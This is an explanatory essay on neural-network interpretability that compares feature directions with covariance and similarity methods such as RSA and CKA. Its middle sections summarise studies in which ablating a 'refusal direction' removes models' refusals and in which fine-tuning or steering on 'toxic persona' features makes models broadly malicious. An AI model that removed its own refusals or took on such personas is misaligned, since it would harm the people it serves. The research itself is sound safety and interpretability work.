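# Second-order statistics and individual features as units of explanation for neural networks

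## Means, covariances and Gram matrices of activations

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and how. A network's internal workings are all numbers, which are hard to interpret even though they are easy to record. An explanation therefore needs units that researchers can find in the recorded numbers, name, and use to account for what the network does. In work on language models, the usual unit has been the single feature, a direction inside the network that represents one concept. Other researchers take their units from second-order statistics, which are averages of products and measure how quantities vary together. Both groups start from the same recordings, and much of their disagreement depends on a small amount of linear algebra.

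### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it produces a vector for every token, called the token's activation. An activation with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector v in that space. The inner product of an activation with v measures how far the activation extends along v, and adding a multiple of v moves the activation along v.

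A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French. The literature uses the word much more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: single neurons, linear directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit. Using "feature" only for the property and "direction" for the vector leaves open whether each property has its own vector, which is part of what the camps dispute.

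Now stack n activations as the rows of a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per dimension. (The rows can also be the tokens of a single text.) Three inputs and two dimensions are enough to show nearly everything that matters:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input a | 1 | 0 |
| Input b | 0 | 1 |
| Input c | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns a direction from labelled activations. Its most common form, as *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes it, is a logistic regression on the activation at one layer and one token. Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains as the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. If a probe has to pick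 out input c, the direction (1, 1) gives inputs a, b and c scores of 1, 1 and 2, for an AUROC of 1. The direction (1, 0) gives them 1, 0 and 1, so c scores higher than b but ties with a, and the AUROC is 0.75 if a tie counts as half a win. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still give badly miscalibrated probabilities.

### Two products of one matrix

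The simplest summary of X is the mean of its rows, here (2/3, 2/3). The mean is a first-order statistic, so it does not record how often dimensions are active together. If the three rows were (1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), the mean would still be (2/3, 2/3), but the two dimensions would be active together on two inputs instead of one.

Multiplying X by its own transpose, in either order, keeps that information. The product XᵀX compares dimensions. Its entry (i, j) is the product of dimensions i and j, summed over all inputs, which gives [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The replacement rows have the same mean but give [[2, 2], [2, 2]], so XᵀX distinguishes the two cases. The product XXᵀ, called the Gram matrix of the inputs, compares inputs. Each entry is the inner product of two rows, which gives [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1], [1, 1, 2]]. Inputs a and b have an inner product of 0, while c overlaps with both.

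An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The 2 × 2 product XᵀX has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the 3 × 3 product XXᵀ has eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. The two products always share their non-zero eigenvalues, but their eigenvectors differ. Here the eigenvalue 3 has eigenvector (1, 1) among the dimensions and (1, 1, 2) among the inputs. The linear-algebra course notes *Gram and Covariance Matrices* derive the general rule from the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, which splits X into a part about inputs (U), a part about dimensions (V) and a set of strengths (Σ). The squared entries of each product add up to 3² + 1² = 10.

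The two products discard different information. *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that U cancels in XᵀX. This product keeps the shape of the cloud of activations but not which token is at which point, so shuffling the rows doesn't change it. In XXᵀ, V cancels, so the product doesn't retain the axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the rows become roughly (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0). The Gram matrix of the inputs stays the same, because for any rotation R the product (XR)(XR)ᵀ equals XRRᵀXᵀ, and RRᵀ is the identity. But XᵀX becomes [[3, 0], [0, 1]]. Its off-diagonal entry is now zero, so the two dimensions no longer appear to go together, even though no input has moved relative to any other.

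How much this matters depends on whether the network's own axes are special. They mostly are not in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes it as having, to a first approximation, no privileged basis. Single entries of XᵀX therefore mean little there, and the matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors mean more. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that any measure of similarity between networks should ignore rotations. It does not extend this to every invertible linear map, partly because training by gradient descent is sensitive to stretching. Stretching, unlike rotation, changes XXᵀ. For example, doubling dimension 1 raises the cosine between inputs a and c from 0.71 to 0.89, even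 though the network's output stays the same if the next layer halves its weights on that dimension.

### From second moment to covariance

Dividing XᵀX by the number of rows gives the second moment, [[2/3, 1/3], [1/3, 2/3]]. The covariance is the result of the same calculation after subtracting the mean from every row. The rows become (1/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3), and the covariance is [[2/9, −1/9], [−1/9, 2/9]].

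Centring changes the sign of the off-diagonal entry. Before centring, the entry is positive because both dimensions are positive on input c. After centring, it is negative because an input that is above average on one dimension tends to be below average on the other. The leading eigenvector also changes, from (1, 1) to (1, −1). Both descriptions are right, but the second moment includes the effect of the mean, since it equals the covariance plus μμᵀ, the table of products of the mean's entries. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses this identity to bound the error from comparing two tasks without centring. The bound depends on the squared length of the mean divided by the overall size of the covariance. In the toy example that ratio is about 2.5, which is too large to ignore.

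Researchers use "covariance" for both centred and uncentred matrices. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, subtracts the mean in a worked calculation, then notes that ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model, relies on an uncentred matrix. Goodfire's researchers do not centre and found that centring brought no improvement; they concede that "second-order pooling" would be a more precise name for their method. Sarfati and colleagues also use the uncentred form and label it so. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead give their classifier the mean and the covariance as separate inputs. The choice affects how much a result can show, because if a probe on the uncentred second moment beats a linear probe on the mean, some of the gain could come from μμᵀ, the outer product of the mean with itself. That part of the gain would not be evidence that variation around the mean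 matters.

A covariance still contains first-order information after centring. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the textbook result that, for two equally common classes such as true and false statements, the total covariance equals the average within-class covariance plus ¼δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the class means. A large difference in means therefore shows up in the covariance. Classes can also have the same mean but different covariances. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds steadily to hate speech and erratically to other text. Its mean response can be the same for both classes, in which case comparing means cannot distinguish them.

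### Four tables called second-order

The names become more confusing when authors lay out their data differently. The course notes put data points in columns, so their Gram matrix is AᵀA and their covariance matrix is AAᵀ, the reverse of the convention above. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) studies "token covariance maps", which have one row and one column for each token of a prompt. As Eliasof notes, such a map is a centred Gram matrix up to a constant factor. It records which tokens have similar activations, so results about it belong with results about similarity.

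Two further tables appear as soon as anyone explains activations by means of features. Suppose each activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Put the directions in the columns of a matrix F and the activity levels in a matrix Z, with one row per input. Then X = ZFᵀ, and the two products become

XᵀX = F(ZᵀZ)Fᵀ and XXᵀ = Z(FᵀF)Zᵀ.

FᵀF is the Gram matrix of the feature directions and shows which directions overlap. ZᵀZ, divided by the number of inputs, shows which features are active on the same input (co-activation). XᵀX and XXᵀ each depend on both F and Z.

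| Table | Formula | Compares | Do its entries change when the axes rotate? | Does it depend on the choice of inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of activations | XᵀX/n, after centring | dimensions | yes | yes |
| Similarity between inputs | XXᵀ | inputs or tokens | no | yes |
| Overlap of feature directions | FᵀF | directions | no | no, once the directions are fixed |
| Co-activation | ZᵀZ/n | features | no | yes |

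The toy matrix shows that the first two tables do not determine the other two. Let input a be a statement in French, b a question in English and c a question in French. On one reading, the network has two features, "French" and "question", with perpendicular directions. Both are active on c, so the features co-activate but do not overlap. On another reading, there is a third feature, "French question", whose direction is halfway between the other two and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Exactly one feature is then active on each input, so there is overlap but no co-activation. Both readings reconstruct X perfectly and therefore give the same XᵀX and XXᵀ, so neither product can be used to tell which reading is correct.

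The three-feature reading is a small case of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions: each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other, and some decoder can still recover every feature's value. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the main tool for undoing superposition, are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. The activations don't force either reading, but an SAE with room for three entries would favour the one with "French question" as a separate feature, because it needs three active entries across the data and the other needs four.

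Overlap and co-activation are distinct quantities. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) define the "effective interference" between two features as the inner product of their directions (overlap) times the average product of their activity levels (co-activation). It is zero under both readings of the toy matrix, in one because the directions are perpendicular and in the other because the features are never active together. Training can link the two quantities. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on twelve features whose correlations form a ring. When the features had to fit in fewer than six dimensions, the learned directions also formed a ring. With twelve dimensions, the directions became perpendicular and the ring vanished from the weights, although the features still occurred together as before.

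### What an explanation has to mention

Claims about one of these tables are often cited as support for claims about another. The covariance probes that Goodfire and Hollinsworth and colleagues built use the covariance or second moment across the tokens of one sequence. Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment, two standard ways of comparing networks, use tables of distances or similarities between inputs, so their success or failure is not direct evidence about covariance probes. Work on rings and clusters of features is about how directions overlap and how that overlap relates to co-activation. Some results draw on two of the tables at once. For example, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions of truth-detecting probes using a cosine weighted by the covariance of the data.

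The algebra also limits what we can learn from a Gram matrix alone. *Weird Features in Protein LLMs*, a post by an independent researcher, displays the similarities between positions in a protein as an image and finds stripes and checkerboards that follow the protein's structure. The post warns that nobody can faithfully recover the features from such an image. This is expected, because XXᵀ combines Z with FᵀF.

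All four tables are computed from the activations X and a choice of features, so they add no information beyond these. It is an open question which tables an explanation of the network must include and which it can treat as by-products. On the individual-feature view, an explanation should list single directions and how active each one is, while overlap and co-activation are side effects of packing many features into few dimensions. On the relational view, the content lies in the covariances and the pattern of similarities between inputs, and any list of directions is one choice of coordinates among many. On the group view, the natural unit is a set of features together with the shape they form, such as the ring of the twelve months, and a single direction may be only part of that unit.

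## The case for individual directions

Researchers who explain networks by single directions start from the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) defines it as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one per feature, and cites support going back to 2013. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction.

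Most later work builds on the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). If features 1 and 2 are active with values x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to tend towards this format because nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps.

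### Three assumptions in one hypothesis

The formula bundles together assumptions that can fail separately:

- One-dimensionality: a single number records how strongly a feature is present.
- Linear readout: the inner product of the activation with a fixed direction recovers that number, at least roughly.
- Additivity: the activation is the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its number.

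Additivity does not follow from the other two. In the toy matrix, suppose that later parts of the network read three directions, "French" at (1, 0), "question" at (0, 1) and "French question" at (0.71, 0.71). Each feature is one-dimensional and has a linear readout. On input c, whose activation is (1, 1), the readings are 1, 1 and 1.41. Multiplying each direction by its reading and adding the results gives (2, 2), which is twice the real activation. To get the right sum, we have to drop either "French question" or the other two, and the network's use of whatever we drop then looks more complicated than it is. The same thing could happen on a large scale. If a model places a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes, some of its circuits may look up facts about elephants while others respond to size, and no single dictionary will have both sets of readings as its coefficients.

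Some researchers who once held that features are one-dimensional no longer do. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah requires only that features combine by addition and that a more intense feature be a scaled-up version of the same vector. A feature can then span several dimensions or trace a curve. He thinks most interpretability work could adapt with little change, because each fixed meaning on the curve still has its own direction, which a linear probe can find.

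### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues used very small networks to show how a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. Each network compresses a list of n feature values x into m dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstructs the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

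For example, a network can represent two features in one dimension by giving feature 1 the direction +1 and feature 2 the direction −1. If only feature 1 is active, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8. Multiplying h by each direction gives 0.8 for feature 1 and −0.8 for feature 2, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 into the correct value, 0. If both features are active at 0.8, they cancel and the network recovers neither. So the arrangement helps only when the two are rarely active together. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 400.

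Networks learned this solution through training. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and dense data, the network represented only the 5 most important features, as a purely linear network always does. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in other geometric arrangements. Elhage and colleagues conclude that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones, though they say it is very unclear how far the toy results generalise. They also chose the toy model's features, so the experiment cannot show that a language model has a definite list of features to find.

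### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions and how they get names

An SAE tries to undo superposition by learning such a list. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long vector of non-negative activity levels, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one dictionary entry, so additivity is built into the tool. In the standard version, training minimises

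‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets how much extra error offsets a one-unit reduction in activity. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every zⱼ and lengthening the directions to compensate. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how active each entry is. Newer designs therefore apply a threshold to each entry or keep only a fixed number of the largest ones, such as 64 out of 131,000.

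Neither term asks whether the network uses a direction. An SAE would favour a separate "French question" entry in the toy matrix because it lowers the charge from 4λ to 3.41λ, whether or not any later layer responds to French questions as such. (Two training runs can also learn partly different dictionaries from the same activations.)

The entries have no labels after training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, labelled theirs by collecting the web documents and chats on which an entry was most active, then reading them by hand and with OpenAI's model o3. They also listed the vocabulary tokens whose output vectors were closest to the entry's direction. A label made from the most active examples describes the strongest cases and may fit the rest poorly. Researchers at Anthropic distinguish a feature's specificity, which is whether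 the concept is present when the feature is active, from its sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present. Top examples provide evidence only about specificity. To estimate sensitivity, the researchers had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to four concepts. One of these, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to measure. The features for the other three did not match their labels perfectly, and several features seemed to cover a broad topic between them.

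### Why prefer directions to relations?

The case for individual directions is partly practical. Once a direction has a name, anyone can compute its inner product with new activations to check whether it is active where its name implies, then add or remove it and see how the output changes. A covariance matrix is harder to work with because it has about 8 million distinct entries for a layer with 4,000 dimensions, and in the residual stream no single entry means much. Researchers who want to find something they can name in the matrix usually compute its eigenvectors, which are also directions.

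Another argument for individual directions is that co-activation can't be tabulated until the features have been chosen, because the table has one row for each feature. Olah similarly suggests that a feature with several dimensions is plausibly a collection of one-dimensional features, although the larger unit may be the more natural description if the values between them also mean something. This argument counts against treating co-activation as more basic than features. It doesn't apply to the Gram matrix of the inputs, which has one row for each input and can be computed without choosing any features.

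Finally, a network can convert a relation into a direction. A neuron in the next layer with weights (1, 1), a bias of −1 and a ReLU outputs 0, 0 and 1 on inputs a, b and c. It detects when "French" and "question" are active together and adds its own output vector to the residual stream, so their co-activation now has a direction. Defenders of single directions infer that if a network uses a combination, a direction for it will appear later in the network. That may well be right for combinations that some neuron computes. But the argument gives no reason to expect directions for other combinations, which can still be informative to an outside observer trying, for example, to detect deception.

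### The refusal direction

The best-known causal evidence concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their method uses only first-order statistics. They averaged each model's activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one mean from the other. They did this at every layer for each formatting token between the instruction and the answer, and used held-out instructions to pick the most effective vector.

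They then removed the component along the vector at every layer and token. The models, which normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, now refused far fewer. Adding the vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the benefits of yoga. One direction was therefore enough to switch refusal on or off. The experiment did not test whether other directions could also do this, although the word "single" in the paper's title suggests that there are none.

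Other directions also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference in means. They found cones spanned by up to five perpendicular directions, in which every positive combination controls refusal. Removing the difference-in-means vector from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing a direction found by gradient descent lowered it only to 56.7. The difference-in-means vector evidently represents something besides refusal.

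In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to incomplete questions. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse at least 92% of both harmful and benign prompts. Some of the similarity in refusal rates must be a ceiling effect, since a model that refuses almost everything has little room to show differences. The style of refusal did vary. Vectors from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't, and those from incomplete requests produced short, confused replies.

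Removing vectors separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. On Gemma, removing a vector for one kind of refusal undid between 0% and 14% of refusals on a mixed test set, while removing a single vector computed from all 11 kinds undid 81%. An SAE helps explain this, because the various refusals share a core of dictionary entries and add others for particular topics and styles. Several of the shared entries were hard to label, since they looked like "harm" in one dataset and "things the model cannot do" in another. Overall, a single direction accounts well for whether these models refuse, but poorly for how or why.

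### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

Arditi and colleagues knew which behaviour they were looking for and built the vector from labelled examples of it. Wang and colleagues studied a harder case, emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, can make it malicious on unrelated questions, and the concept responsible isn't named anywhere in the training data.

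Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million entries on activations from a middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 entries whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine entries concerned sarcasm. The toxic persona entry led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire entry did lead to more factual errors.

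On this account, the model learns a range of characters in pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters that would give such answers, along with their other behaviors. This explanation uses named units, and few people would have guessed it from the training data.

Trying 1,000 directions and keeping the ten strongest could produce strong ones through selection alone. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control for this on open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. From the entries whose activity had shifted most, they chose about 30 per model by reading the labels and drew another 50 at random for comparison.

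| Model | Misaligned answers, entries chosen by label | Misaligned answers, random entries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Each figure is an average over entries, with each entry at its best coherent strength. The labels therefore carry information about causes, which is probably the strongest result in favour of naming directions. The averages are low because only a fifth of the candidates induced misalignment at all, though a few had very strong effects. In a fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, one "harmful jailbreak persona" entry produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

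Other findings fit this simple account less well. The size of an entry's shift did not predict how well it steered the model, and some of the entries that were best at causing misalignment failed to remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that the persona exists before fine-tuning, since it extracts the persona from the model before that stage and compares it with matched random controls. But it extracts a subspace, which can contain many directions.

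### Error correction specific to feature directions

Steering shows that pushing along a direction can change a network's behaviour, but not that the network processes that direction differently from others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether it does, using a prediction about superposition. If a network computes with overlapping directions, each active feature interferes slightly with others, and the network has to suppress this interference while keeping the real signals. It should therefore respond more to a push along a feature's direction than to one along an arbitrary mixture of directions.

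In language models, a push to the activations at an early layer hardly changes later layers until it passes some threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards each of two directions and towards mixtures of them, and recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer changed by a set amount. They summarised each pair of directions by an exponent p. For two equally sensitive directions, their formula implies that a push towards an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push towards either direction alone to have the same effect. At p = 2 the factor is 1, so only the overall size of the push matters. As p grows, the factor rises towards 1.41.

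| Directions | How they were made | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | difference of means over matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE | the 33 most active entries of one SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | optimised, without labels, to change later layers as much as possible | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Random difference | difference of means over prompts paired at random | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
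| PCA | leading eigenvectors of the covariance of activations | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random | drawn uniformly | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

The random differences are the most demanding control, because they differ from the contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. The PCA row bears most directly on the dispute with the relational view, because it shows that the leading axes of the covariance were no more special to the network than random directions. Some difficulty is expected mathematically, since at p = 2 the response depends on a quadratic form, vᵀAv, which can single out at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. That is too few if the layer stores features in superposition.

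The contrastive result held in five more models. The effect is small, though. With an exponent p of 2.42, an even mixture of two directions needs a push about 6% larger than either direction alone. In a toy network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to a push 12% to 15% larger. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. The language-model figures may therefore be low because the candidate directions are only approximately right. The MELBO interval overlaps with the baselines, so that row is weak evidence by itself.

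A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They concede that similar results could occur without any fixed feature directions if the network pulls activations back towards a curved surface on which normal activations lie.

### The "strong" feature hypothesis

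In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers it well supported that networks represent some or many features as directions. He distinguishes this weak claim from the strong claim that networks represent all or nearly all features this way. People often add the assumption that each direction has one meaning which a person can understand in isolation. Together with the strong claim, this assumption implies that a long enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the model, which Smith thinks is probably false.

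One of Smith's reasons is that a catalogue of features can grow without explaining more. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six directions describe it, but a large SAE may learn nine entries such as "red circle". At the extreme, an SAE could have one entry for every data point. Olah's model knew about small San Francisco coffee shops for which a dictionary of 13 million entries had no features. He took this as a sign that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. On Smith's view, the model may know some of these things without having a direction for each.

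Smith borrows this idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program can move its knights correctly because many small circuits work together, even if no part of it represents the rule. Other internal variables may have a direction but no meaning outside the computation, like a loop counter in a program. Even a clean "Arabic" feature does not explain how the network recognises Arabic. In a comment under the same essay, Smith accepts that a mechanism hard to express in terms of directions would count against the strong claim, and warns that people could always defend the claim by defining "feature" more vaguely.

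One reply is that features can be useful without being the network's true primitives. Software testers divide possible inputs into classes that a program should handle alike, then test a few from each class. A "red circle" feature can likewise identify a useful class of inputs if the network treats all red circles similarly and blue squares differently, even if it computes colour and shape separately. The refusal and persona results require only that a direction picks out a kind of situation and that changing the direction has the expected effect.

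A description by cases does not cover a combination absent from the SAE's training data, whereas a description in terms of colour and shape would still apply. This matters for the safety strategy of listing every feature in a model and checking that each is safe, which Smith traces back to *Toy Models of Superposition*. A list of useful cases can help people find and correct known problems, but only something close to the strong claim would justify treating the list as complete.

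## The case for similarity and covariance structure

A catalogue of directions is useful only if each entry means something by itself. In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman instead studied how representations relate to one another. They asked people to judge how similar pairs of US states are in shape, first from the states' names and then from outlines. The two sets of judgements agreed closely, so people's mental images preserved the similarities between the real shapes. Shepard and Chipman called this correspondence a second-order isomorphism because it holds between two sets of relations. The representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon, but it doesn't have to be square itself.

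On this view, an explanation of a neural network should start with the similarities between its activations, XXᵀ, before considering any single activation or axis. RSA and CKA are now the most widely used methods for comparing these similarity matrices.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists needed a way to compare brains with computer models. A direct comparison requires knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron, and usually nobody knows. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) avoids the problem by comparing tables of dissimilarities. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, divide the method into three steps:

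1. Give both systems the same inputs and record each system's activation for every input.
2. Within each system, compute the dissimilarity between every pair of activations. The resulting table has one row and one column per input.
3. Correlate the entries of the two tables. To find out whether the correlation could be chance, shuffle the input labels many times and recompute it.

The toy matrix from earlier has inputs a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1). The squared distances are 2 between a and b, 1 between a and c, and 1 between b and c. A second network has the same activations except that dimension 1 is twice as large, so its squared distances are 5, 1 and 4. The RSA score is the correlation between (2, 1, 1) and (5, 1, 4), which is 0.69. Many brain studies use only the rank order of the distances, which gives a score of 0.87 here.

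The choice of distance also matters. A popular one is 1 minus the correlation between two activations across dimensions. The correlation subtracts each activation's average over its dimensions, so rotating the axes can change the result. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distance, which makes Euclidean distance a better fit for the residual stream.

RSA can reveal differences that a probe would miss. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain-imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger in which activity in an early visual area, V1, clustered by colour well enough for a decoder to tell colours apart. But the distances between colours matched human perception only in a later area, V4. A colour probe would succeed in both areas without revealing that only V4 places orange between red and yellow. This matters for generalisation because a later stage that learns something about red can easily extend it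 to orange only if the two are represented close together.

### Deriving linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment starts from the Gram matrices of the inputs instead of their distances. Let X and Y be the activations of two networks on the same n inputs, with the mean subtracted from every column. The networks can have different numbers of dimensions, since XXᵀ and YYᵀ are both n × n. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives a large number if the same pairs of inputs are similar in both networks. Kornblith and colleagues point out that this sum can also be computed from the dimensions:

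tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ‖·‖² is the sum of its squared entries. YᵀX contains the inner product of every dimension of one network with every dimension of the other. Two networks therefore agree about which inputs are similar to exactly the extent that their dimensions covary, added up over all pairs of dimensions.

The sum still depends on scale, since doubling every activation in X quadruples it. Dividing by the value each network gets when compared with itself removes this effect:

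CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The score ranges from 0 to 1. Other kernels, or measures of similarity between inputs, can replace the inner product. Kornblith and colleagues found that one common alternative, a Gaussian function of distance, gave similar results in most of their experiments.

For the two toy networks, the centred Gram matrices, multiplied by 9 to clear the fractions, are

[[5, −4, −1], [−4, 5, −1], [−1, −1, 2]] and [[8, −10, 2], [−10, 17, −7], [2, −7, 5]].

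The products of matching entries add up to 225. The squared entries add up to 90 for the first table and 684 for the second, so CKA is 225/√(90 × 684), or 0.91.

The table below compares the toy activations with several altered versions of them. It includes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the combinations of dimensions in each network that correlate most strongly. The CCA score is the average squared correlation.

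| Second network | RSA (squared distances) | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All activations doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dimension 1 doubled | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Dimension 1 multiplied by 10 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Activations of a and c exchanged | −0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |

RSA and CKA ignore rotation and overall scale but respond to stretching. CCA ignores every invertible linear map, including stretching, which causes the problem in the last row. Three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and a linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA gives a perfect score to every pair of two-dimensional networks on three such inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that an index that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish one network from another once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there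 are inputs. Ignoring stretching would also discard real regularities, since networks trained from different random starting points tend to have similar leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance).

In the last row, exchanging a and c changes which inputs are neighbours, yet CKA is still 0.70, the lowest value any relabelling of these three inputs can give. RSA scores can fall below zero because RSA subtracts the average distance before comparing. A CKA score therefore means little without a baseline for the same number of inputs and dimensions.

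Both methods also assume that geometry matters in addition to information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead defines two representations Z₁ and Z₂ as similar if neither provides information about the input beyond what the other provides: I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0, where I is mutual information and X here is the input. By that definition, every network in the table is equivalent to the original, because all of them keep the three inputs distinct. Anyone who prefers RSA or CKA has to explain why the distances matter when the information is the same.

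### What a linear readout can recover

One explanation is that distances determine how easily later parts of a system can read the information. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, make this precise for a neuron that receives a weighted sum of a population's noisy activity. They use the table G = XXᵀ/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Unlike CKA, this doesn't require centring the activations first. They call G a second moment because they average over neurons, but it compares inputs, so it belongs with the similarity tables.

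Let f be a vector with one number per input that describes the property to decode. For instance, f = (1, −1, 0) contrasts a with b. A readout direction v of length 1 picks up the signal fᵀXv. The signal is largest when v points along Xᵀf, where its square is fᵀXXᵀf, or d · fᵀGf. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best linear readout depends only on this quantity and the length of f. In the toy matrix, the contrast between a and b has a squared signal of 2 and f has a squared length of 2, so their ratio is 1. The contrast between c and the other two, f = (−1, −1, 2), has the same squared signal but a squared length of 6, so the ratio is ⅓. With the same noise, the signal-to-noise ratio in power is therefore three times as high for separating a from b as for separating c from the rest.

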